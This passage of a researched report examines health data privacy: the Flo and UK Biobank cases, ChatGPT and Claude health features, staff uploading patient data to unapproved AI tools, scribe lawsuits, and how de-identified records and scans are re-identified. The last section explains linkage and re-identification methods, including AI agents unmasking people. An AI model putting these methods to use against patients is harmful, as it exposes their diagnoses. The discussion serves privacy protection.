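The Flo case avoided both problems that defeated Prismall. All the users had answered the same compulsory survey after receiving the same privacy promises, so the jury could decide for everyone at once. The California users also relied on a wiretapping law from the 1960s that carries a penalty of $5,000 per violation, which Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping* (2025) calls a viable blueprint for future cases. No user had to prove she had lost money. The judge accepted that losing control of private information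 was a concrete injury in itself, whether or not anyone later anonymised the data.

In September 2025 the users asked for $5,000 each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025). At that rate, Meta would owe $500 million for every 100,000 people in the group. Damages that large might change how a technology company designs its software, whereas it can easily absorb its share of a $59.5 million settlement split among three companies.

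The users had less success with their claim against Flo under California's medical confidentiality act. During the trial, the judge saw "an insurmountable problem" with it because the evidence did not show that Flo was a health care provider, that its users were patients or that their answers about periods and pregnancies were medical information, as the act defines those terms. Flo settled before he ruled. The verdict against Meta, which was based on a law against eavesdropping, covers only people who used Flo in California between November 2016 and February 2019. Users in places without a similar law could not rely on the verdict.

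### UK Biobank data on a Chinese marketplace

A serious dispute in 2026 over a national health dataset involved approved researchers. UK Biobank, a charity, holds health data on 500,000 volunteers and shares it, without names or addresses, with researchers around the world. On 14 April, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was advertising its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by the technology company Alibaba.

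UK Biobank staff found more than 160 listings on the site that they needed to check, according to a report by its oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026). Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants. One of these described data on all 500,000 volunteers, including coded diagnoses. UK Biobank compared the advertised data with its own systems and traced it to research projects it had approved at Chinese hospitals.

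At the Second Xiangya Hospital, a postgraduate who was not part of the project used a colleague's login. A temporary employee at Tongji Hospital gained access through a registered researcher's account. The remaining listing is still unexplained. It showed participant codes from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but a dataset the hospital obtained from the seller came from a different project in Shanghai. Much of this account comes from the hospitals, and UK Biobank cannot verify it independently.

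The data got out through a gap that UK Biobank already knew about. Until 2024, approved researchers could download participants' data to their own computers. Since then, nearly all have had to work on an online platform that blocks downloads of the original files. They could still download their results, such as tables for a journal article, and nobody checked whether those files contained individual records. UK Biobank believes that the people responsible altered the data and exported it as results. It had been developing an automatic check, and in 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government to keep GP records off the platform until a check was in place.

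UK Biobank told the Information Commissioner on 17 April and the government on 20 April, but the volunteers did not find out until 23 April, when a minister made a statement in Parliament and UK Biobank posted a notice on its website. Emails to them started on 28 April and letters on 1 May. The committee admitted that this had taken too long.

Alibaba removed the listings. According to the German broadcaster DW, the minister told Parliament that the company did not believe anyone had bought the data. UK Biobank also believes this, although a contractor working for it obtained an extract of the data from one listing. The charity banned the hospitals behind the three listings and closed the platform to all researchers. The Information Commissioner's criminal investigators began examining whether a third party had committed an offence.

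Older copies may be harder to control. Researchers who downloaded data before the 2024 change could keep it until their projects ended, and UK Biobank relied on them to delete it afterwards. It now plans to audit deletions, starting with the riskiest cases. A UK Biobank statement describes its earlier response, in March 2026, to a Guardian report that some researchers had accidentally posted participants' data online while sharing their computer code. Volunteers can withdraw from the study, but withdrawing doesn't retrieve copies already on other computers.

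In July, the Department of Health and Social Care published guidance called *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). According to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026), the guidance focuses on a framework called the Five Safes, which covers whether the data, projects, people, settings and outputs are safe. At UK Biobank the data had no names and the projects had approval, but people borrowed logins and nobody checked the outputs. Progress Educational Trust also reported that the platform would reopen in phases from September.

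The platform did not reopen in September as planned. On 22 October UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, said an independent security firm had confirmed that the platform met its security requirements. He was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The reopening now seems close or under way, since the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a briefing on 16 December about the staged return of access.

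### Are partnerships worth the risk?

Supporters of partnerships argue that hospitals lack the engineers and computing power to build AI on their own. Even NHS England used technology companies' computing power for Foresight. DeepMind built Streams in about five months, and the Royal Free was using it on patients by February 2017. If hospitals refused all this help, many useful tools would arrive late or not at all.

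The Royal Free stopped using Streams to detect kidney injury around November 2019 and had abandoned the app completely by January 2023. The patients' data had gone to a company for a product that lasted six years at most. Future partners could reduce the risk of sharing patient data for a short-lived product by starting with made-up data, as DeepMind did, and moving to real records only when a test requires them.

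Patients may also feel that a company has taken something from them if it uses NHS records to build a product and sells it for profit to hospitals around the world. A contract could give the hospital that shared the records a share of the revenue or a discount on the product. That would be fairer to taxpayers, but it would also give the hospital a financial reason to share more data, and the patients would still not have agreed to it.

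Patients' actions give some idea of what they will accept. UK Biobank tried to contact about 425,000 participants after the listings came to light. In the first month it received 1,716 calls and emails, or at most about one for every 250 people, and it described the number of withdrawals as relatively low. But these participants had volunteered to support research, and some may never have opened the letter. The NHS opt-outs over Palantir also involved only a small share of patients. These low numbers don't show that everyone else approves. Many of the Royal Free's patients might have accepted an app that protects kidneys and still objected to the wider commercial rights in the contract, but nobody gave them that choice.

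Of the objections to sharing data, partners can do most about the lack of control over it. A hospital can require the company's engineers to work only in a secure environment, and can inspect every file they take out. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the UK Biobank incident to argue that oversight must continue after researchers get access, and that institutions should answer for what happens to the data later. Inoue is not arguing against commercial involvement or international research as such.

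Closer oversight requires money and time. UK Biobank expects manual checks of researchers' files to take a lot of work, and its automatic system is not due until early 2027. UK Biobank also depends on an outside company to run the platform. To find out who had exported what, it had to ask that company for the access logs, which it warned might be incomplete.

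## What happens to health information typed or spoken into AI assistants?

Patients also give health information to technology companies directly, by asking a chatbot about a symptom or a test result. By July 2026 more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Hospital staff type patients' details into AI tools too, sometimes without permission, and some doctors use software to record consultations.

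### What ChatGPT stores

OpenAI launched a health service inside ChatGPT in January 2026. Users in the United States can connect their medical records, Apple Health or Health Connect, the Android counterpart. Suppose Anna connects her clinic's patient portal, which lists her tuberculosis, and asks whether she can visit her pregnant sister. OpenAI then holds the conversation and a synced copy of her records. It may also hold a "memory", a note that ChatGPT saves from one conversation to personalise later ones.

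Anna has to delete each of these separately. If she disconnects the portal, OpenAI deletes the synced records within 30 days, but any conversation that quotes them stays in her history, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*. Ordinary chats stay until she deletes them. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says the company removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons. A file she uploaded may remain in her library after she deletes the chat.

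OpenAI lets a limited number of staff and contractors read chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, help users and fix faults, deal with legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It logs each access. On the help page describing this access, OpenAI asks users not to enter sensitive information they "would not want reviewed or used", although it also invites them to connect their medical records.

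### A promise about training that changed

ChatGPT Health was at first a separate space within ChatGPT. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI promised not to train its main models on conversations there. But more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, where that promise did not apply.

In July OpenAI dropped the separate space and let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation. It said it would not train on those records, or on conversations that used them, regardless of the user's training setting. ChatGPT would ask for permission before using the records, unless the user turned off the prompts.

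OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, still applies the promise to the synced records but no longer to the conversations. OpenAI may now use chats that refer to connected records to improve its models, though users can turn this off in their settings. The default permission has also changed to "Allow low-risk actions", which is listed after a setting that allows reading, so ChatGPT can apparently consult the records without asking each time.

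A conversation about a health record can contain information from the record. If Anna asks what her laboratory result means, the answer will probably repeat the result. OpenAI may train on that answer, even though it won't train on the laboratory's report.

Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), had warned in January that only OpenAI's own promises bound it and that it could change its terms at any time (EPIC, *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*, 2026). The July promise lasted less than four months. OpenAI's reason for the change is that these conversations can make ChatGPT a better health assistant, which would benefit many people. Still, a user who connected her records in July because of the promise now has to find a setting to get the same protection, and OpenAI says in the notice only that it "may"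 alert users to important changes.

Anthropic offers a similar connection for its chatbot, Claude. Users verify their identity with the company HealthEx and log in to their patient portals. HealthEx combines the records, and Claude retrieves the parts it needs for each question. Users can withdraw access, and Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026) includes a promise that nobody will use their health data to train models. That promise sounds broader than OpenAI's current terms, though it depends on whether "health data" includes what users type about their records. *Health Care Without the Hospital*, a comparison of the two services by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that Claude subscribers can also connect Apple Health, Health Connect and the laboratory-testing company Function.

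### The court order to keep deleted chats

A court can override a company's deletion policy. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted the company to keep ChatGPT's output as possible evidence. From mid-May 2025, under a court order, OpenAI preserved temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. If a user asked about an HIV test that June and then deleted the conversation, OpenAI still kept it.

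OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) called the newspaper's demand an overreach that conflicted with the company's privacy commitments. The order to keep chats did not affect the versions of ChatGPT for large organisations and universities. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October it still held some data from April to September, which it said only a small legal and security team could open.

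The same litigation has since extended to other chats. On 5 January 2026 a federal judge upheld orders for OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified chat logs, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes them as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. In March a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A random sample of 20 million logs is bound to include questions about health, even though the case has nothing to do with medicine.

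### What protects users outside HIPAA

HIPAA usually doesn't apply to a consumer chatbot because the company that runs it is neither a covered entity nor working for one. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, an earlier help page, said so explicitly.

OpenAI also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare to hospitals. It will sign a business associate contract for that product, and by default it does not train its models on what staff enter. OpenAI can therefore receive Anna's diagnosis with HIPAA's protection if her doctor enters it in that product, or without it if she types it into consumer ChatGPT herself.

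Companies that offer consumer AI products largely set their own rules for handling health information, Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Axios (*OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate*, 2026). The United States has no general privacy law, but a few narrower laws apply.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule. The rule covers companies outside HIPAA that offer "personal health records", meaning electronic records that can draw identifiable health information from several sources and that exist mainly for the individual's own use. A chatbot that combines data from a patient portal and Apple Health seems to fit this definition, though a single chat about a cough probably doesn't. After a breach, which includes sharing data without the user's authorisation,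 the company must notify the FTC and, within 60 days, the people affected. The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, a prescription discount company that had passed users' health information to advertisers such as Facebook.

Under the rule, users get a warning after something has gone wrong. It doesn't limit how much data a company may collect, or stop the company from training on chats if the user has authorised it. The FTC can also sue a company that breaks its privacy promises, so the exact wording of those promises matters.

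Washington State's My Health My Data Act goes further. Since 2024, companies have needed consent to collect or share a consumer's health data beyond what they need to provide the service she asked for, and a signed authorisation to sell it. Consumers can demand deletion and can sue. Nevada has a similar law, but individuals can't sue under it. OpenAI's privacy notice says some of the information in its health service may fall under both laws, and Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* has additional disclosures for residents of Washington and similar states.

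In Washington, OpenAI's November change could raise the question of whether the company needs consent to train future models on conversations like Anna's. She asked for an answer about visiting her sister, and OpenAI does not obviously need to train a future model to give her one. If it does need consent, a setting that she must find and switch off may not be enough, because the act requires a clear affirmative choice.

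In Europe, consumer chatbot companies will often rely on users' explicit consent to process health data under the GDPR. Users can ask for a copy of their data or ask for it to be erased. OpenAI did not offer its January service in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and record connections are still available only in the United States. Europeans can still type their symptoms into ordinary ChatGPT, and the GDPR covers those chats.

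### Staff who use unapproved tools

Hospitals can lose control of patients' data even if they choose their AI suppliers carefully. In October 2026, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore notified 3,182 patients that a worker had uploaded their data to an AI tool the hospital had not approved (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). The data was in a spreadsheet about patients treated between May and September. It may have included names, treatment dates, record numbers, hospital departments and medications, according to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026).

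The hospital found the upload during an internal review. It told the employee to delete the prompt, the conversation and the file, asked the AI company to delete the data, and retrained staff. It also apologized to patients and offered them a year of free credit monitoring, which can reveal that someone has opened a bank account in a patient's name. But the spreadsheet contained no Social Security numbers or financial details. The medications are more sensitive, because a list of antiretroviral drugs next to a name would suggest that the person has HIV. Credit monitoring can't detect that kind of exposure.

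Johns Hopkins Medicine tells patients in *AI Use in Patient Care* that it built security and privacy into its AI from the start. This may well be true of its approved tools, but it doesn't help a patient whose details an employee enters into an unapproved one.

These mistakes can also happen in studies that have passed ethics review. Researchers at Loma Linda University Health (2026) in California had an ethics board's approval for their study, but on 25 May someone accidentally uploaded a file to an outside AI platform without permission. The file may have included record numbers, dates of birth and some details of orthopaedic care. Researchers at Weill Cornell had also put data into AI tools without permission.

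Monument Health, which runs hospitals and clinics in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that searches medical research to answer clinical questions. One of its physicians had entered information from more than 100 patient records into the tool. Monument's chief information officer, Patrick Woodard, then faced objections to the block, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026). Other hospitals are building such tools into their record systems. A hospital with a suitable contract and technical controls can permit the same use that another hospital treats as a privacy problem.

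Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how often staff enter identifiable data into unapproved tools. The closest evidence shows only how much clinicians use one popular product, OpenEvidence. A study in the medical journal JAMA, which ICT&health summarises, counted 271 million questions to it from 952,008 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026, or about 285 each. Most of those questions may not have identified a patient, but if one in a thousand did, that would be 271,000 disclosures.

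Known cases probably understate the problem. HIPAA requires a hospital to alert the media only when a breach affects more than 500 residents of a state, so a doctor who pastes one discharge summary into an AI assistant is unlikely to make the news. If the doctor used a personal phone, the hospital may never find out.

Doctors have an understandable reason to share patient details with a chatbot, since it gives more useful answers when it has them. They could often leave out the identifiers. "A woman in her forties with tuberculosis and abnormal liver tests" is enough for a question about drug doses, without her name or record number. Removing identifiers from a long note takes time, though, and a busy doctor may miss one. Staff are more likely to use their own accounts if a hospital bans every outside tool without providing an approved one.

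### Software that records the consultation

An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The clinician starts an app that sends the audio to the vendor's servers, where software transcribes it and writes a draft. The clinician corrects the draft before it goes into the patient's record. The vendor is normally a business associate under HIPAA.

The recording of a visit contains more than the note. A doctor who types her own notes can leave out a patient's remark about his brother's drinking, but an AI scribe sends it to the vendor before anyone decides whether it belongs in the record. This is a particular concern in therapy. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, announced in 2024 that it would introduce a scribe called Abridge, and its mental health clinicians are among the intended users. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be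 recording your mental health care visits* (2026) describes privacy worries among patients and practitioners. HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes that a therapist keeps separate from the main record, so a scribe's draft that goes straight into that record would not qualify.

HIPAA doesn't require a patient's consent to record a visit for treatment, but some states' eavesdropping laws do. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. In many other states, one person's agreement is enough, and that person can be the doctor.

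Jose Saucedo, a patient of Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, sued the provider under California law in November 2025. He alleges that Sharp began using Abridge in April and that a clinic recorded his appointment in July without telling him. He found out when he read his notes, according to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* (Becker's Hospital Review). He also accuses Sharp of falsely documenting that patients had consented, according to *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025).

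*The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, by Glacis, a company that sells AI compliance services, adds that Saucedo contacted the clinic and allegedly received an apology. The clinic told him that the audio would stay on the vendor's servers for about 30 days and that the clinic could not get it deleted sooner. Prompt deletion normally protects patients, but in a dispute like this one the audio is also the best evidence of whether the doctor asked for consent. Once it is deleted, the court has only the written note, which Saucedo says is false.

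Sharp told ArcaMax that patient safety and privacy were its "top priorities at all times" and that it could not comment on pending litigation. The proposed class action would include other patients and cites damages of $5,000 per violation, the same amount available to Flo's users under California law.

In April 2026 patients brought a similar case in federal court against two other Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, according to TechTarget. Both had also used Abridge. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* notes that Abridge's website gives clinicians a script for asking permission. This supports the company's position that it expects clinicians to ask, but the script doesn't protect patients if a busy doctor skips it. A clinic could make the app start only after the patient has agreed on a screen. The Sharp case was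 still open in spring 2026, so these remain allegations.

### "I have HIV" in three settings

How well an American patient's words are protected depends on where the patient says them. In the table, "approved assistant" means an ambient scribe and "consumer chatbot" means ChatGPT.

| | Said to a doctor | Recorded by an approved scribe | Typed into a consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main protection | HIPAA and medical confidentiality | HIPAA, the vendor's contract and some states' recording laws | The company's terms, the FTC and some states' health-data laws |
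| Who receives it | The clinic, and the insurer if it appears on the bill | The same, plus the vendor | The company and its contractors |
| Use for training | Possible later, under research or de-identification rules | Depends on the contract | Possible unless the user opts out |
| Can the patient delete it? | Usually not | Usually not from the note; the vendor may delete the audio on a schedule | Yes, with legal and security exceptions |

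Patients have the most control over deletion when they use a chatbot. An American clinic must usually keep medical records for years, and HIPAA lets patients request corrections but not erasure. A patient who wants to ask one anonymous question about HIV might reasonably prefer a temporary chat to a permanent entry in her medical record. OpenAI says it keeps temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety and does not train on them.

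Most US states recognise a privilege that can keep a patient's conversations with a doctor out of court, although it has many exceptions, and chatbot users have no equivalent. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an "AI privilege" during the dispute over deleted chats. Such a privilege would help patients, but it would also help OpenAI resist demands for evidence in lawsuits against it. Legislators could avoid some of this conflict of interest by giving the privilege to the user and barring the company from invoking it for its own benefit.

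### Do privacy worries keep patients away?

Patients say they are less willing to use AI for health care if it needs their personal data. This finding comes from an Ipsos survey for Wolters Kluwer, which sells medical information and software, reported in *Data privacy concerns could hold patients back from using AI* (Vaidya, 2026). About 89% of respondents wanted humans to oversee AI's answers in health care. Although 40% used AI every day in their personal lives, fewer than a third used it to find a doctor, deal with their insurance or plan a diet.

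The survey had only 254 respondents, so a figure such as 40% could be off by about six percentage points in either direction. Vaidya attributes the low use of AI for these tasks to a lack of trust, but some respondents may not have needed a new doctor or a diet plan. Respondents also worried about accuracy, so it is hard to separate out the effect of privacy concerns.

People may also say one thing about privacy and do another. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's weekly health users rose from over 230 million in January 2026 to more than 300 million in July, despite the publicity about preserved chats. Those figures are global and include people who ask about a headache without giving their name. A better test would be the share of eligible users who connect their medical records, and how many disconnect them after the terms change. OpenAI could publish both numbers without revealing anything about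 individual patients.

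## Can de-identified records and scans be traced back to a person?

Re-identification means identifying the person a de-identified record or scan came from. An attacker usually does this by matching it with information about named people. Hospitals can easily delete names and record numbers, but a patient's diagnoses, dates and anatomy also distinguish her from other people, and developers need many of those details to train models.

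### What the law counts as de-identified

HIPAA allows two methods of de-identifying records. Under one, called Safe Harbor, a hospital deletes 18 listed identifiers. It may keep the year of an event but not the day or month, and it may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must put everyone aged 90 or over in one group.

The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining details could identify someone. HHS gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. Knowing that researchers have traced similar data to patients doesn't by itself count as actual knowledge, so a hospital that knows this can still use the method.

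The other route is Expert Determination, in which a specialist judges whether the risk that the expected recipient could identify anyone is "very small". HHS doesn't set a numerical threshold for this. The specialist can reduce the risk by deleting values, making them less exact or altering them slightly. One common target is k-anonymity, which requires every record to share details such as age, sex and postal area with at least k − 1 others. If k is 5, an attacker who knows those details about Anna will find at least five records that could be hers. But if all of those records list tuberculosis, the attacker still learns her diagnosis.

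HHS accepts that both methods leave some risk. Some experts put an expiry date on their certificates because technology and public data change, though HIPAA doesn't require one. Because de-identified data falls outside HIPAA, the hospital doesn't have to make recipients promise not to identify patients.

Under the GDPR, data is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology involved. The GDPR has no list of identifiers to delete, so a dataset that meets the Safe Harbor standard can still be personal data in Europe.

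It was less clear how this test applies when one organisation holds the list of names and another receives only codes. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). After a Spanish bank failed, an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte without first telling the people who wrote them.

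The court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify the people in it. But the agency had a duty to inform people whether or not Deloitte could identify them. That duty depends on whether the organisation collecting the data can identify them at the time of collection, according to the court's press release, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025). The judges sent the case back to a lower court.

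The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines the key terms identically, according to the law firm Baker Botts' commentary *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*. Anna's coded X-ray might therefore not be personal data for a developer that receives it, even though it is for the hospital that keeps the list of names. The developer's legal duties would then depend on how hard it is to re-identify her in practice.

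### How linkage works

According to HHS, an attacker can link a record to a person only if the record is distinctive, a source that contains names exists, and the attacker has some way to match the two.

Postal area, birth date and sex can be enough to single a person out. Suppose Anna lives in a postal area of 25,000 people. Over 80 years there are 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. If residents were spread evenly across them, an average of 24,999 ÷ 58,400, or about 0.43, other residents would share Anna's combination. The probability that nobody else shares it is e^−0.43, or about 65%.

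Estimates for the real American population are similar. According to HHS, the combination of birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of residents. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney put the figure at 87% in 2000. She had also identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching records without names to public records. Her findings directly influenced the Safe Harbor rules, according to *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

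Safe Harbor removes most of this risk. Birth year and sex alone give 160 combinations, so in an area of 20,000 people Anna would share hers with about 125 others. HHS cites an estimate that the combination of birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for only 0.04% of Americans.

The record still contains her diagnoses. If Anna had a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the expected number of other people in the area with her birth year, sex and disease would be 0.0125, so she would almost certainly be the only one. An attacker would still need a source that connects her name to the disease, such as a fundraising page or a local news story.

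Hospitals often release records for only a sample of their patients, which gives some protection. In an example from HHS, a dataset contains one 25-year-old man from a region where five such men live. His record is unique in the dataset, but an attacker who knows only his age, sex and region has a one-in-five chance of picking the right man.

More detail reduces that protection. Rocher and colleagues estimated in 2019 that 15 attributes would be enough to identify 99.98% of Americans. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (2025) cites this to argue that a large dataset doesn't necessarily make its participants safer. Patients in a collection of brain tumour scans face a higher risk because the disease is rare, which leaves an attacker fewer people to consider. But an attacker would need to know all 15 attributes to reach Rocher's rate, and Safe Harbor removes or blurs some of the most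 useful ones, such as date of birth.

A genome can also be traced to a person through relatives. Fathers pass the Y chromosome to their sons, and in many countries they pass on their surname too. In *Identifying personal genomes by surname inference* (2013), which Tonekaboni and colleagues cite, Gymrek and colleagues used this pattern to infer the surnames of men whose genomes had no names attached. The surname can come from a genealogy website where a distant cousin has uploaded his own results, so a man can become easier to identify without sharing anything himself.

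### Faces, lungs and retinas

A head MRI shows the shape of the face, so software can use the boundary between skin and air to build a three-dimensional model and compare it with photographs. Schwarz and colleagues showed in 2019 that this works when a hospital removes identifying details only from the metadata, according to *The spectrum of data sharing policies in neuroimaging data repositories*. In 2022, Schwarz's team matched MRI scans to photographs of the same patients with 97% to 98% accuracy, and CT scans with 78% accuracy, according to *Development of a defacing algorithm*.

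The researchers already had a photograph of each patient, but an attacker searching the internet has to rule out far more strangers. If the software wrongly matched one stranger in 10,000, a search of a million photographs would produce about 100 false matches. Details such as age and city would then help the attacker narrow them down.

Chest X-rays show no face, but the shape of the ribs, heart and lungs differs from person to person. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) used a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients to build a system that judges whether two images show the same person. It was right 95.55% of the time and had an AUC of 0.994, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

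The system doesn't produce a name, but an attacker who had a named X-ray of Anna, perhaps stolen from another clinic, could search a developer's training set for X-rays of the same chest and read the diagnosis attached to any match.

People are much worse than software at tracing de-identified scans back to a patient. In *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk* (2026), Fink, Römer and colleagues asked radiologists at German hospitals to read ten chest X-rays labelled with made-up names. At least a day later, each radiologist saw new X-rays of six of those patients and X-rays of six strangers. The 33 radiologists in the main analysis said they remembered half of the earlier patients, but also a fifth of the strangers. They correctly recalled a patient's made-up name or place in the sequence in only 5 of 396 cases. If a collection of 1,000 X-rays contained one patient whom a radiologist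 had seen before, only about one in 400 claims to remember a patient would be correct. Ethics committees that restrict sharing because a radiologist might recognise someone are probably focusing on the wrong risk.

The retina has a distinctive pattern of blood vessels. Press coverage in March 2026 gave 94% as the rate at which foundation models re-identified people from retinal images, but the figure is doubtful because two articles describe it differently. It came from a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* on an earlier study. The Week's *Can AI identify you from medical images?* quotes the commentary as reporting "re-identification rates up to 94 per cent". AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes* instead gives 94% as the accuracy with which models predicted demographic details, such as age or sex, which don't identify a person on their own, and treats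 re-identification as a separate finding.

Seibel, Brügge and colleagues (2026) tested re-identification directly in *Revealing Eye-dentity*. They trained a small classifier on features that existing, unmodified foundation models extracted from cross-sectional scans of the retina, and conclude that these features allow re-identification. A developer could therefore build a matching tool without training a large model.

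AI can also predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans, while radiologists do no better than chance, according to *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*. Race alone doesn't identify a patient, but it can shorten an attacker's list of candidates.

### Language models and clinical notes

Doctors' notes contain many clues to a patient's identity that aren't on HIPAA's list of identifiers. *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned* (2025) sorts these clues into six groups: unusual diseases or events, social details, places and organisations, mental health, contact with the police, and crime. The clues often appear together, and patients who visit frequently accumulate more of them.

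Jiang and colleagues tested how much these clues reveal. They took 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, and removed the identifiers with a standard program called Philter. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict six facts from the redacted text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's area was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note. For about 17,000 patients whose notes the model had not seen, they searched a database of all the patients for people who matched the predictions and picked one at random.

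The best version of the attack found the right patient 0.34% of the time, or about once in 300 attempts. An attacker who always guessed the most common value for each fact would succeed 0.0091% of the time.

Redaction also did little to hide where patients lived. The model's AUC for predicting a patient's borough was 0.83 with the original notes and 0.78 with the redacted ones. With the diagnosis alone, it was 0.59, slightly better than guessing.

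At a success rate of 0.34%, an attacker with notes from 50,000 patients would get about 170 names right and nearly 50,000 wrong, with no easy way to tell which were right. The test also assumed that the attacker had the hospital's complete patient database, which few outsiders would have. But BERT is tiny by current standards, and the attack didn't use the internet.

AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as web search, may do much better. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested them on 822 artificial interviews about work, based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. The best agents named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Among answers that the six strongest set-ups marked as high-confidence, 89% to 97% were correct, so an attacker could discard most of the wrong names. If the same were true of medical notes, a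 low overall success rate would be less reassuring. But the study chose people with a public presence online, and most patients would be harder to find.

Agents also reduce the skill an attacker needs. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without customers' names. When the attacker had the least information, agents identified 79.2% of the customers, while an older matching method identified 56.0%.

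Recovering a patient's name from a redacted document is still difficult without outside information. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) found that the risk remained fairly small unless the attacker had the original text or a short list of candidates. An employee of the patient's hospital, or anyone who has stolen its patient list, may have such a list.

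### How much the defences miss

Removing patient details from a scan's metadata is fairly easy because each field has a label. However, some machines also print those details on the image itself, so hospitals need software that can find and remove text from images.

Hospitals can protect faces in head scans with "defacing" software, which removes or alters the facial surface. In *Assessment of Defacing Techniques on Medical Images for Radiation Therapy*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four such tools on scans of 88 brain patients and 97 head and neck patients, measuring how well face-recognition software could still match the altered scans to the originals. With the best tool, Quickshear, the AUC was between 0.61 and 0.74, depending on the type of scan (0.5 would be chance). The other three protected patients less well. Matching a defaced scan to an ordinary photograph would probably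 be harder.

Defacing can also damage the data. In head and neck cancer, for example, the tumour may be close to the tissue that the software removes. Blurring the face keeps more of the image, but an experiment with scans of 581 people, described in *Pseudonymisation of neuroimages and data protection*, suggests that AI may be able to reverse the blurring. Black bars over the eyes in clinical photographs give only limited protection against AI that reconstructs faces, according to *How much of a face is a face*.

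Redaction software for notes varies even more. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a model trained on one collection of notes found only 39% of the names in a different collection of nursing notes. Older programs that look names up in dictionaries found 97%. Hospitals should therefore test a redaction tool on their own notes before relying on it.

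People miss many identifiers too. *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019) reports that 14 clinicians who searched 130 notes by hand in a 2008 study found between 63% and 94% of the identifiers. These misses also affect how software is tested, because developers usually measure a program against identifiers that people have marked. If those people overlooked a name, the program isn't penalized for missing it. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) describes a language model that, given instructions tailored to the hospital, found identifiers that both the software and the people marking the notes had missed.

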